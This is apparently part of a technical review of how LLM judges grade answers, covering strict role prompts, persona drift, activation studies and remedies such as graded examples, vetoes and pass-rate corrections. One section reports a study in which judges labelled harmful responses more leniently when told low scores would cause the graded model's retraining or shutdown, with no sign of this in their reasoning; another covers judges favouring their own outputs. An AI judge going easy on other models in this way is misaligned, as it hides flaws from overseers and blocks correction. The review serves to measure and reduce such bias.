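A strict prompt can make the comments colder without changing the verdicts. A post on mpt.solutions reports a test of this with Claude Sonnet 5 on 72 student answers with known verdicts. Under the default prompt, the model was to act as a precise and warm teaching assistant and first name what the answer got right. Under the strict prompt, it was to act as an examiner and not praise, soften or give the benefit of the doubt.

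| | Default prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 69 of 72 | 68 of 72 |
| Partly correct answers marked incorrect | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Comments that open with something the student got right | 54 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| Comments with scolding phrases | 0 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Average length of comment | 37.8 words | 32.8 words |

The model marked the same three partly correct answers incorrect under both prompts. Its comments changed much more, though over half still opened with something positive under the strict prompt. This isn't necessarily leakage, because many of the answers got something right.

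This is one author's test of one model on one task. The default judge was already 96% accurate, so the strict prompt had little leniency to correct. The test was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The judge gave at least partial credit to the other 21 partly correct answers under both prompts, but that could easily happen even if the strict prompt made it fail 10% of such answers. Totals can also stay similar when individual verdicts change in opposite directions.

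The grading method may matter more than the model. This judge decided whether an answer met each yes-or-no criterion, and the program calculated the verdict from those decisions. The author expects a judge that assigns scores directly to be more sensitive to its role, and larger tests support this. *Who Drifted* (2026) found that a stricter prompt lowered a judge's average scores for 1,498 chatbot answers by 0.043 to 0.152 points on four of five criteria, and for 1,498 summaries by 0.097 to 0.230 points on all four criteria. A routine change of model version made the scores more lenient, but the shifts from the stricter prompt were roughly two to three times as large. Song and colleagues' strict role also lowered direct scores.

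Evidence from inside models also suggests that tone and verdict can change independently. Models process text by computing long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can look for directions in them that correspond to particular behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for agreeing with a user's false claim and for praising the user excessively. The researchers could strengthen or weaken either behaviour without disrupting the other. A prompt that removes praise might therefore leave the model just as likely to accept wrong answers.

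The author on mpt.solutions concludes that warmth makes a judge almost no worse. That may be true when the warmth comes from a line in a prompt, but *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models to be warm also makes them more sycophantic. Training changes a model's weights, so it can alter accuracy along with tone even where a prompt changes only the tone.

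A developer can check whether a strict role changes the verdicts or mainly the tone by running the same answers under strict, neutral and permissive instructions, as Zhang and colleagues did. They counted a verdict as robust if it stayed the same under all three. For a strict role, too much stability on borderline answers could be a bad sign, since the instruction should affect those answers. If the comments change but the borderline verdicts don't, the role has mainly changed the tone.

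### Telling the judge what a low grade will lead to

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges soften their verdicts when a low score would have consequences for the model under evaluation. They used 1,520 responses, mostly to harmful requests, of four types: safe and helpful, subtly harmful or flawed, refusals, and openly harmful. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled every response safe or unsafe under each of four system prompts, giving 18,240 judgments.

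Every system prompt began "You are a helpful AI assistant". The baseline added nothing. The other three added a paragraph about what the scores would lead to:

- **Retraining:** models with consistently low scores would undergo mandatory retraining.
- **Shutdown:** models with consistently low safety scores would be permanently removed from use.
- **Deployment:** models with consistently high safety scores would go to millions of users.

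Gupta and colleagues expected the threat of retraining to make judges lenient, the threat of shutdown to make them even more lenient, and telling them that high scores would lead to deployment to make them stricter. But the largest lenient shift they highlight came in the deployment condition. The DeepSeek-R1 judge labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses in one dataset unsafe at baseline and only 23.3% in that condition.

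The two safety datasets, HarmBench and WildGuard, gave 72 combinations of judge, condition, dataset and response type. Gupta and colleagues report that the shift was zero or lenient in 58 of them, but their detailed results contain only 56 such cases, 46 lenient and 10 zero. The other 16 shifts were stricter. The next table averages the detailed results over the three judges and four response types. Negative numbers mean the judges labelled fewer responses unsafe.

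| Dataset | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | −3.2 points | −2.0 points | −2.8 points |
| WildGuard | −1.1 points | −0.7 points | +0.4 points |

The average effect is smaller than the peak suggests. Retraining had a larger effect than shutdown, contrary to the prediction. The surprising deployment result depends on the dataset, since on WildGuard two of the three judges became slightly stricter in that condition, as the researchers had expected. The published averages across both datasets (−3.0, −2.6 and −3.0) show larger effects than the detailed results support. Those results average about −2.2, −1.3 and −1.2.

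Some of the leniency came from a change of threshold. With the threat of retraining, Qwen labelled fewer subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe (32.7%, down from 38.7%), but it also labelled fewer safe responses unsafe (7.3%, down from 10.0%). Its ability to tell the two types apart ($d'$) stayed at about 1.0, while its threshold ($c$) moved from −0.78 to −0.95.

The design can't show that concern for the other model caused the shift. Gupta and colleagues didn't test an extra paragraph that mentioned no consequences, so any added text about an evaluation might have had a similar effect. The three conditions also shared one baseline. If a judge happened to be strict in its baseline run, all three conditions would look lenient, so the 72 results are less independent than they appear. None of the prompts assigned the judge a strict role, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a role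 would reduce the effect.

Gupta and colleagues searched the DeepSeek-R1 judge's reasoning for words and phrases about retraining, shutdown, deployment and consequences, and report no matches in 4,560 judgments. If the reasoning never mentions the stakes, reading it can't reveal the bias. But the search terms included common words such as "production" and "consequence", which should turn up now and then in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of zero may mean the search did not work properly. Even a working search could miss a concern expressed in other words.

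A developer can run a better-controlled version on any judge. The judge grades the same labelled answers three times under its usual strict role, once with no added text, once with a stated consequence and once with a neutral sentence of similar length. If TNR falls only with the consequence, the stated consequence is affecting the grades. The remedy is to leave it out of the prompt, since grading an answer rarely requires information about what will happen to its author.

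### What a role prompt changes inside a model

Looking at activations can show how far a role moves a model from its default character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in four steps:

1. They drew up 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role.
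2. GPT-4.1 mini sorted the responses by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it.
3. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the responses that showed it. The result is a role vector, a list of numbers that describes the model's typical state in that role. They made separate vectors for full and partial role-play.
4. They applied principal component analysis to the role vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on.

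The first component was very similar in all three models, with theatrical and fantastical characters at one end and professional roles at the other. The table lists the five roles most closely aligned with each end.

| Model | Role-play end | Assistant end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | bohemian, trickster, bard, prophet, romantic | engineer, analyst, researcher, examiner, forecaster |
| Qwen 3 32B | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant |
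| Llama 3.3 70B | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant |

The researchers then located the default assistant by recording each model's activations without a role. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the assistant was only 0.03 from the end of the first component. On the next nine components it was at least 0.27 from either end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

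$$\text{Assistant Axis} = \text{mean activations as the default assistant} - \text{mean of the fully played role vectors}$$

The axis points from role-play towards the default assistant, in nearly the same direction as the first component. Projecting a response's activations onto the axis shows how assistant-like the model's state is at that point.

Examiner, evaluator and reviewer lie near the assistant end, which suggests telling a model to be an examiner moves it very little along this axis. The models' answers to direct questions also fit this. When given one of 50 roles near the assistant end, such as lawyer or debugger, they typically took on the job but still described themselves as AI. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered "Qwen".

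The idea that a strict judge remains a lenient assistant underneath is only an inference. Lu and colleagues measured the roles while the models answered general questions, not while they graded, and didn't test whether a model nearer the assistant end accepts more bad answers. The closeness could equally mean that the default assistant already behaves much like an examiner. Gemma's default state was close to the traits "methodical" and "conscientious", which a good judge needs, while Llama's was close to "supportive" and "generous".

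A role that barely moves the model along this axis can still change it in other directions. Llama's third component seemed to run from passionate to robotic, and "examiner" was among the five roles nearest the robotic end. A strict examiner might therefore stay just as assistant-like on the first component but become noticeably colder.

The closest available test measured harmful answers, not leniency. The further a role took a model from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model answered a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. So position on the axis can predict some behaviour. To test for a link with leniency, researchers would need to record a judge's position on the axis while it grades labelled answers, then push its activations along the axis and see whether $c$ or $d'$ changes. Even if moving a judge away from the assistant end made it stricter,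 the move might also make it less safe.

### How role-play overlaps with storytelling

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study role-play in finer detail. These are separate networks that break a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or behaviour. The study covered Gemma 3 4B as the default assistant, in an assigned role, and as the writer of a story with characters. The roles were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog.

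The researchers filtered out features that were rare or equally common everywhere, then counted how many of the rest were strongly present in two settings at once.

| Layer of the model | Features after filtering | Assistant and role-play | Role-play and story | Assistant and story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 108 | 30 | 7 | 1 |
| Middle | 225 | 44 | 14 | 7 |
| Late | 196 | 24 | 7 | 4 |

Role-play had much more in common with the assistant than with storytelling. Features linked to the assistant's habits and identity stayed active when the model played a role but were almost absent when it wrote characters in stories. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for each of the four roles.

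Role-play and storytelling shared features that make the text more immersive. One of these features was active in all the stories the model wrote on request and in at least 97.5% of samples for the janitor, robot and dog. It was active in only 45% of samples for the teacher and 4.3% for the assistant. The teacher's style was also the most similar to the assistant's. If an examiner is like the teacher, a strict role may change how the assistant speaks without the immersion of a fictional character.

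This fits the results of Lu and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about judges. The model is small, and the study included no examiner or grading. The conversations were emotional, so it isn't surprising that a feature for validating emotions was active in nearly all of them. A useful follow-up would be to check whether that feature is active when a strict judge reads a bad answer, and whether suppressing it changes the verdict.

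### Roles in long grading sessions

A role can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. The role stayed in the system prompt, and the conversations fitted within the models' context windows, so the role never dropped out of the input. Even so, the models gradually became less faithful to the character and more like the same model with no role. By the end, wording that distinguished a model with a role from the same model without one was about 41% less common.

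The roles faded faster when users asked for practical help than when they asked about the character. Larger models held their roles better, but still lost some of them. A grading session is a long series of practical tasks, so a strict role might fade in the same way. By contrast, Laddha and colleagues suggest that a role's influence grows as the judge reasons for longer, but they studied the length of a single reply. An examiner differs less from the assistant than a vampire does, so the change might be smaller or harder to notice.

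*Back in Style* (2026) suggests that models tend to drift back to an assistant's voice when the prompt states the persona only once, at the start. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a different failure, in which the persona remains in the conversation but is missing from the system-level instructions. A developer should therefore check that the program still sends the strict role with every call.

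The closest study of actual grading is *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026). They gave Grok 4.1 Fast the role of a "strict but constructive teaching assistant" and had it grade 50 reports by graduate students. In one condition, it graded each report separately. In the other two, the prompt included all its previous grading, and it graded the reports in opposite orders. They ran each condition three times.

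Grades given with the history differed significantly from those given separately, and the history also changed the ranking of the students. Of the 12 reports that human graders had marked low, separate grading put five (41.7%) in the bottom fifth, while the two long sessions put four (33.3%) and three (25.0%) there. With so few reports, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the grades rose or fell, so the result can't show that the judge became more lenient. The earlier grades may also have served as anchors, as the failing scores did in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment. Long prompts can also cause leniency in other ways. When Zhang and colleagues asked a small judge to check a list of criteria in one call, it accepted more of them at every position, and the increases were largest in the early and middle parts of the list. A fading role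 would more likely have its largest effect near the end.

A developer can separate these explanations by placing the same labelled answers at the beginning, middle and end of a long session, and varying whether the answers before them are mostly good or mostly bad. If TNR falls with position regardless of what came before, the role is probably fading. If TNR depends on the quality of the preceding answers, the judge is comparing each answer with the others or copying its earlier grades. Grading each answer in a fresh context, with the strict role in every call, avoids both problems.

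## What to add when the prompt is not enough

If a judge still accepts too many bad answers after the developer has changed its prompt, the remedy depends on the results of the labelled test. If discrimination ($d'$) is high, the threshold ($c$) is very negative and the judge returns scores, the developer can use the labelled answers to choose a higher pass mark. If $d'$ is low, the developer needs to give the judge more information, such as the correct answer, or use a better judge.

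### Errors that the judge notices but the system ignores

Sometimes the judge finds an error, but the surrounding system loses the finding. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge marked each conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. The system's automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch.

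The judge did report such defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a bug note on 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with confirming the order or with the contents of the cart. The judge had no category for these problems, so it marked 113 of the 114 as failures of brand voice. The quality check did not use these marks, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A stricter judge would not have changed the result, because the judge needed more categories and the check needed to use its marks. Some of the notes may have been false alarms, so a developer who makes these changes should measure TPR as well as TNR afterwards.

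Other errors were hard to find without more information. To spot an invented total, for example, a judge has to compare it with the prices in the cart, and a program can often do this better. Zhang, Wang and Lei point to a benchmark for similar agents that compares the final database state with the expected one, without using a judge.

### Graded examples in the prompt

A few worked examples can show a judge where the pass mark lies, which the word "strict" does not. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on edited charts. Each judge received an instruction such as "move the legend to the top left", the original chart and the result. It had to reject the result if the edit was wrong or anything else had changed for the worse. Experts had labelled 163 results as good and 172 as bad. The prompt already described the model as a strict judge and required the result to pass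 every criterion.

| Judge | TPR, no examples | TNR, no examples | TNR, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1% | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.0% | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 84.0% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 77.3% | 32.6% | 32.0% |

The two strongest judges gained 20.3 and 12.9 percentage points. Qwen and InternVL caught six or seven more bad charts, which could be chance. LLaVA-Critic-R1, a model trained to critique other models' answers, did not improve.

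Wu and colleagues report only the TNR for judges given examples, so we can't tell whether the judges became better at finding errors or just rejected more charts. If the examples only moved Gemini's threshold, its TPR would have fallen to about 84%, and it would have caught 35 more bad charts and rejected 18 more good ones. If its TPR stayed near 95%, the examples helped it recognize what counts as a fault. That seems possible, because an unwanted side effect of an edit is easier to show than to describe.

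A prompt whose examples are mostly acceptances can make a judge more lenient, so developers should include plenty of rejections, preferably of answers that look good at first sight. They should also keep the examples out of the test set.

### Letting a few judges overrule the rest

A majority vote does little against leniency if most of the judges are lenient. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, rejecting a programming comment if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. The veto raised the true negative rate from 19.2% under a majority vote to 30.9%, with a true positive rate of 95.5%.

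With 900 good and 100 bad answers, the veto would catch about 31 bad answers and reject about 40 good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would catch 54 bad answers and reject 146 good ones. The veto uses 14 calls per answer but separates good answers from bad only slightly better than Gemini alone, with a $d'$ of about 1.20 compared with 1.07.

Lowering the cut-off so that one judge could reject a comment would raise TNR to about 74%, because all 14 judges missed the other 26% of the invalid comments. But it could also reject up to 42% of the valid comments, because only 58% of them had all 14 judges' approval. The true figure may be lower, since some judges returned no usable verdict. The developer needs human labels to choose a cut-off between these extremes.

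Missing verdicts affected the veto less than the majority vote. Jain and colleagues used each method to estimate the share of valid comments from six models. The majority vote's largest error was 14.8 percentage points with the original data and 4.8 after they had repaired many of the unusable replies. The veto's largest error was 2.8 points after the repair and about the same before it.

Asking the same judge several times is a weaker remedy, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Wu and colleagues took the majority verdict of up to nine runs. This helped GPT-5.2 somewhat on edited charts and Gemini 3 Pro on reproduced ones, but most open models improved little or got slightly worse.

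### Correcting the total instead of the verdicts

Sometimes a developer needs only the overall share of good answers, for example to compare two versions of a model. It is then possible to leave the judge as it is and correct its pass rate. The formula for the pass rate given earlier can be solved for the true share of good answers, $g$, as Lee and colleagues recommend:

$$g = \frac{\text{share judged valid} + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

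The lenient judge in the earlier example had a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, and it passed 93.9% of the answers:

$$g = \frac{0.939 + 0.25 - 1}{0.96 + 0.25 - 1} = \frac{0.189}{0.21} = 0.90$$

This recovers the true share of 90%. Epidemiologists have long used the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction doesn't change any individual verdict. The judge has still accepted 75 of the 100 bad answers, and the developer still doesn't know which ones. The correction is therefore useful for reporting overall quality, but not for filtering training data or deciding which answers to release.

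The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the pass rate and TPR. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the pass rate by almost five, so a pass rate of 92.9% instead of 93.9% would lower the estimate from 90% to 85%. If the true TPR were 98% instead of 96%, the estimate would be 82%. An error in TNR matters much less here because there are few bad answers, and a TNR of 30% instead of 25% would raise the estimate only to 92%.

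If the developer measures TPR on 280 good answers, TNR on 150 bad ones and the pass rate on 1,000 others, the 95% confidence interval for $g$ will be about ±13 percentage points. If people instead labelled a random sample of 430 answers, with no judge involved, the interval would be about ±3 points. With a judge this poor, the correction is worthwhile only if the developer can reuse the labels for many later batches.

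As TPR + TNR approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes useless. At exactly 1, the judge accepts good and bad answers at the same rate, so its pass rate carries no information about quality. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case from its analysis for that reason. The coffee brand's quality check, for example, passed every conversation in the batch, so its TPR is 100%, its TNR is 0%, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

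### When the labels come from another model

Reusing labels assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model it grades, which was not true of the biology answers that Fiedler studied. In one comparison, correcting both models with the same rates ranked the better model lower, with a confidence interval that seemed to exclude the true result. In a simulation where TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this shared correction gave worse results than no correction.

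Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's rates separately for each model before sharing any labels. Another method, PPI++, holds up better when the judge is poor:

$$g = \text{human pass rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's pass rate on the full batch} - \text{judge's pass rate on the labelled sample})$$

The method starts with the share of good answers in a human-labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust that share. It chooses the weight $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a judge that adds little information gets little weight. The drawback is that it generally needs a labelled sample from each model.

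Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate correction based on regression. They started with the pass rate each of 14 judges gave each of 14 models. They then searched for the 14 quality levels and 28 judge error rates that best explained these 196 pass rates while staying close to the available human labels. Without labels, the largest error in estimated quality was 15.8 points. With labels for one model, the method was about as accurate as the veto, and with labels for five models the error fell to 1.2 points.

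The regression's average error of 1.2 points is less impressive than it looks. Only six models had human labels, so each test used five of them and checked the result on the sixth. The 1.2 points is an average over six such tests, whereas the veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six errors. The models were also very similar, and five of the six had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid comments. Using no judge and simply guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The regression improved on that by about one point, but needed some 200 hours of human labelling for five of the models. It might be more useful for models that differ more, but its assumption of stable error rates would then be harder to defend.

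### Nine strategies compared

Some cheaper remedies change only the prompt or the number of calls. Soumik (2026), in another study called *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt, on five judges. Each judge chose one of two answers or declared a tie. Soumik counted how often these choices matched human preferences on 400 pairs from MT-Bench. The study also used 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer was clearly better but the other was superficially attractive.

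Two strategies changed only the prompt, making the judge either score five criteria or reason step by step before choosing. A third ran the plain prompt with the answers in both orders and declared a tie if the choices disagreed. A fourth combined all three. The remaining four used several runs, several models, a reference answer, or a fuller combination. The table shows the average change from the plain prompt over the five judges, in percentage points, for the four strategies with detailed results.

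| Strategy | Calls per pair | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score five criteria | 1 | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| Reason step by step | 1 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| Try both orders | 2 | +2.1 | −6.1 |
| All three combined | 2 | +4.7 | −4.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning was the only one that helped on average on both benchmarks. More than half of its gain came from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which rose from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar. On MT-Bench, the combined strategy raised Claude to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest result on that benchmark. Both gains from the combined strategy remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

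The combined strategy also cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. Ties explain much of the difference between the MT-Bench and LLMBar results. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but four of the five judges rarely did with the plain prompt, so a method that produced more ties could match people more often. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is a mistake.

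Soumik also found that formatting can influence judges. In 30 pairs of answers with the same content, four of the five judges preferred the version with headings and bullet points to the one in plain prose 73–97% of the time, whereas two people did so 57% of the time. If formatting isn't part of what the judge should assess, converting all answers to plain text before grading would remove this influence.

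These results come from pairwise comparison, so they are weak evidence about leniency. None of the nine strategies was a strict role, and the judges date from 2024 and 2025. A developer who grades single answers should retest step-by-step reasoning by measuring TPR and TNR, especially since longer reasoning made a strict role more harmful for some judges.

### Judges trained for grading

A developer can use a model trained on examples of grading instead of prompting a general one. In a review of earlier work, Soumik describes Prometheus 2, an open model of this kind, as competitive with commercial models at grading against set criteria, but warns that such judges may do poorly on subjects missing from their training.

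Wu and colleagues found, for example, that LLaVA-Critic-R1 accepted 72.2% of the results on edited charts, while its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accepted 48.7%. LLaVA-Critic-R1 had learned to critique answers to general questions about images, not charts.

| | Base model | LLaVA-Critic-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited charts, TPR | 56.4% | 77.3% |
| Edited charts, TNR | 58.7% | 32.6% |
| Reproduced charts, TPR | 95.5% | 98.1% |
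| Reproduced charts, TNR | 32.7% | 9.4% |

On edited charts, $d'$ changed only from 0.38 to 0.30, but $c$ moved from 0.03 to −0.60, so the trained judge differed mainly in having a lower threshold. On charts that a model had tried to reproduce from an image, $d'$ also fell, from about 1.25 to 0.76. When another system revised 100 charts using the trained judge's feedback, their average score dropped by 1.4 points, whereas feedback from Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 7.3.

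Training doesn't always make a judge lenient. JudgeLM 7B, the small trained judge in the trivia test, leaned towards rejecting answers. Calling a model a "critic" or "judge" therefore doesn't show where its threshold lies, and a trained judge needs the same labelled test as any other. If the developer trains one, the training data should contain many bad answers from the task it will grade, including convincing ones.

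### Steering the judge's activations

A developer with access to a model's weights can also change its activations while it grades. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Breaking the Mirror* to reduce self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B. The model compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5, and the majority vote of three other models served as the correct answer.

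In one method, the researchers averaged the judge's activations on biased choices and on unbiased choices. They added the difference between the two averages, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer of the model. In another method, they found the vector by optimisation. They also tried warning the judge about self-preference in the prompt and fine-tuning it on examples of good choices.

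The warning reversed none of the cases in which the judge had wrongly chosen its own summary. Fine-tuning reversed 49% of them, and three of the four steering vectors reversed 97%. But a vector could achieve this by making the judge always choose the other summary. The next table shows how often the judge chose GPT-3.5's summary after each change. The steering column gives results for the averaging method when the prompt showed who wrote each summary.

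| Original choice | Best result | After steering | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly chose its own summary | 100% | 97% | 49% |
| Rightly chose its own summary | 0% | 93% | 11% |
| Rightly chose GPT-3.5's summary | 100% | 80% | 92% |

The steered judge chose GPT-3.5's summary nearly all the time, whether or not it was better, so steering had mostly replaced one bias with its opposite. Even the mildest of the three strong vectors reversed 47% of the judge's justified choices of its own summary and 50% of its justified choices of GPT-3.5's. Fine-tuning corrected fewer mistakes but preserved many more of the good choices.

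Steering may also target the wrong thing, because a vector built without controlling for ordinary misjudgment could capture a mixture of favouritism and ordinary error. When Roytburg and colleagues applied that control on a set of mathematics problems, almost 99% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. For now, steering is a research method. A simpler remedy is to use a judge from another model family or the five-criteria prompt that Yang, Hu and colleagues tested.

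### Developers' rules for their models

AI companies also publish rules for their models, and some are relevant to grading. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to evaluate other models, including its own copies and successors, "without special leniency". In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic or change the facts in an answer to suit a user's phrasing. OpenAI's rule is about conversations with users, but a judge that followed it should also resist a user's praise for the answer it is grading.

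A rule describes what the company wants, but training may only partly achieve it. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Anthropic published its constitution, yet it gave slightly higher scores to the story constraints that Chae and colleagues labelled as its own. A developer therefore can't rely on the rule instead of testing the judge, although this result doesn't show that Claude passes its own bad answers.

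### Costs and evidence

The remedies differ greatly in cost and in how much human labelling they need. All of them need a labelled test set to check the result, so the table lists only the labels needed in addition to that set.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Extra human labels | Evidence on leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pass mark | None | None | Raises TNR and lowers TPR; no gain in discrimination |
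| Graded examples | Longer prompt | A few | Large TNR gains for two strong judges; TPR unknown |
| Minority veto | One call per judge | None | TNR 11.7 points above a majority vote, on one task |
| Corrected total | Almost none | Many, ideally for each model | Improves estimates only; verdicts stay the same |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Longer replies | None | Better choices between pairs; leniency not measured |
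| Trained judge | Training and hosting, or an existing model | Many, if the developer trains it | Mixed; one was more lenient than its base model |
| Activation steering | Access to the weights and technical work | Examples of good and biased choices | One small model; also reversed many good choices |
| Developer's rules | None | None | Indirect |

A higher pass mark and graded examples are the cheapest additions to try. If neither raises $d'$, the money is probably better spent on a stronger judge, reference answers or checks that a program can run. Price is a poor guide to a judge's strength. In Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy matched human preferences slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did, at about a fifteenth of the cost.
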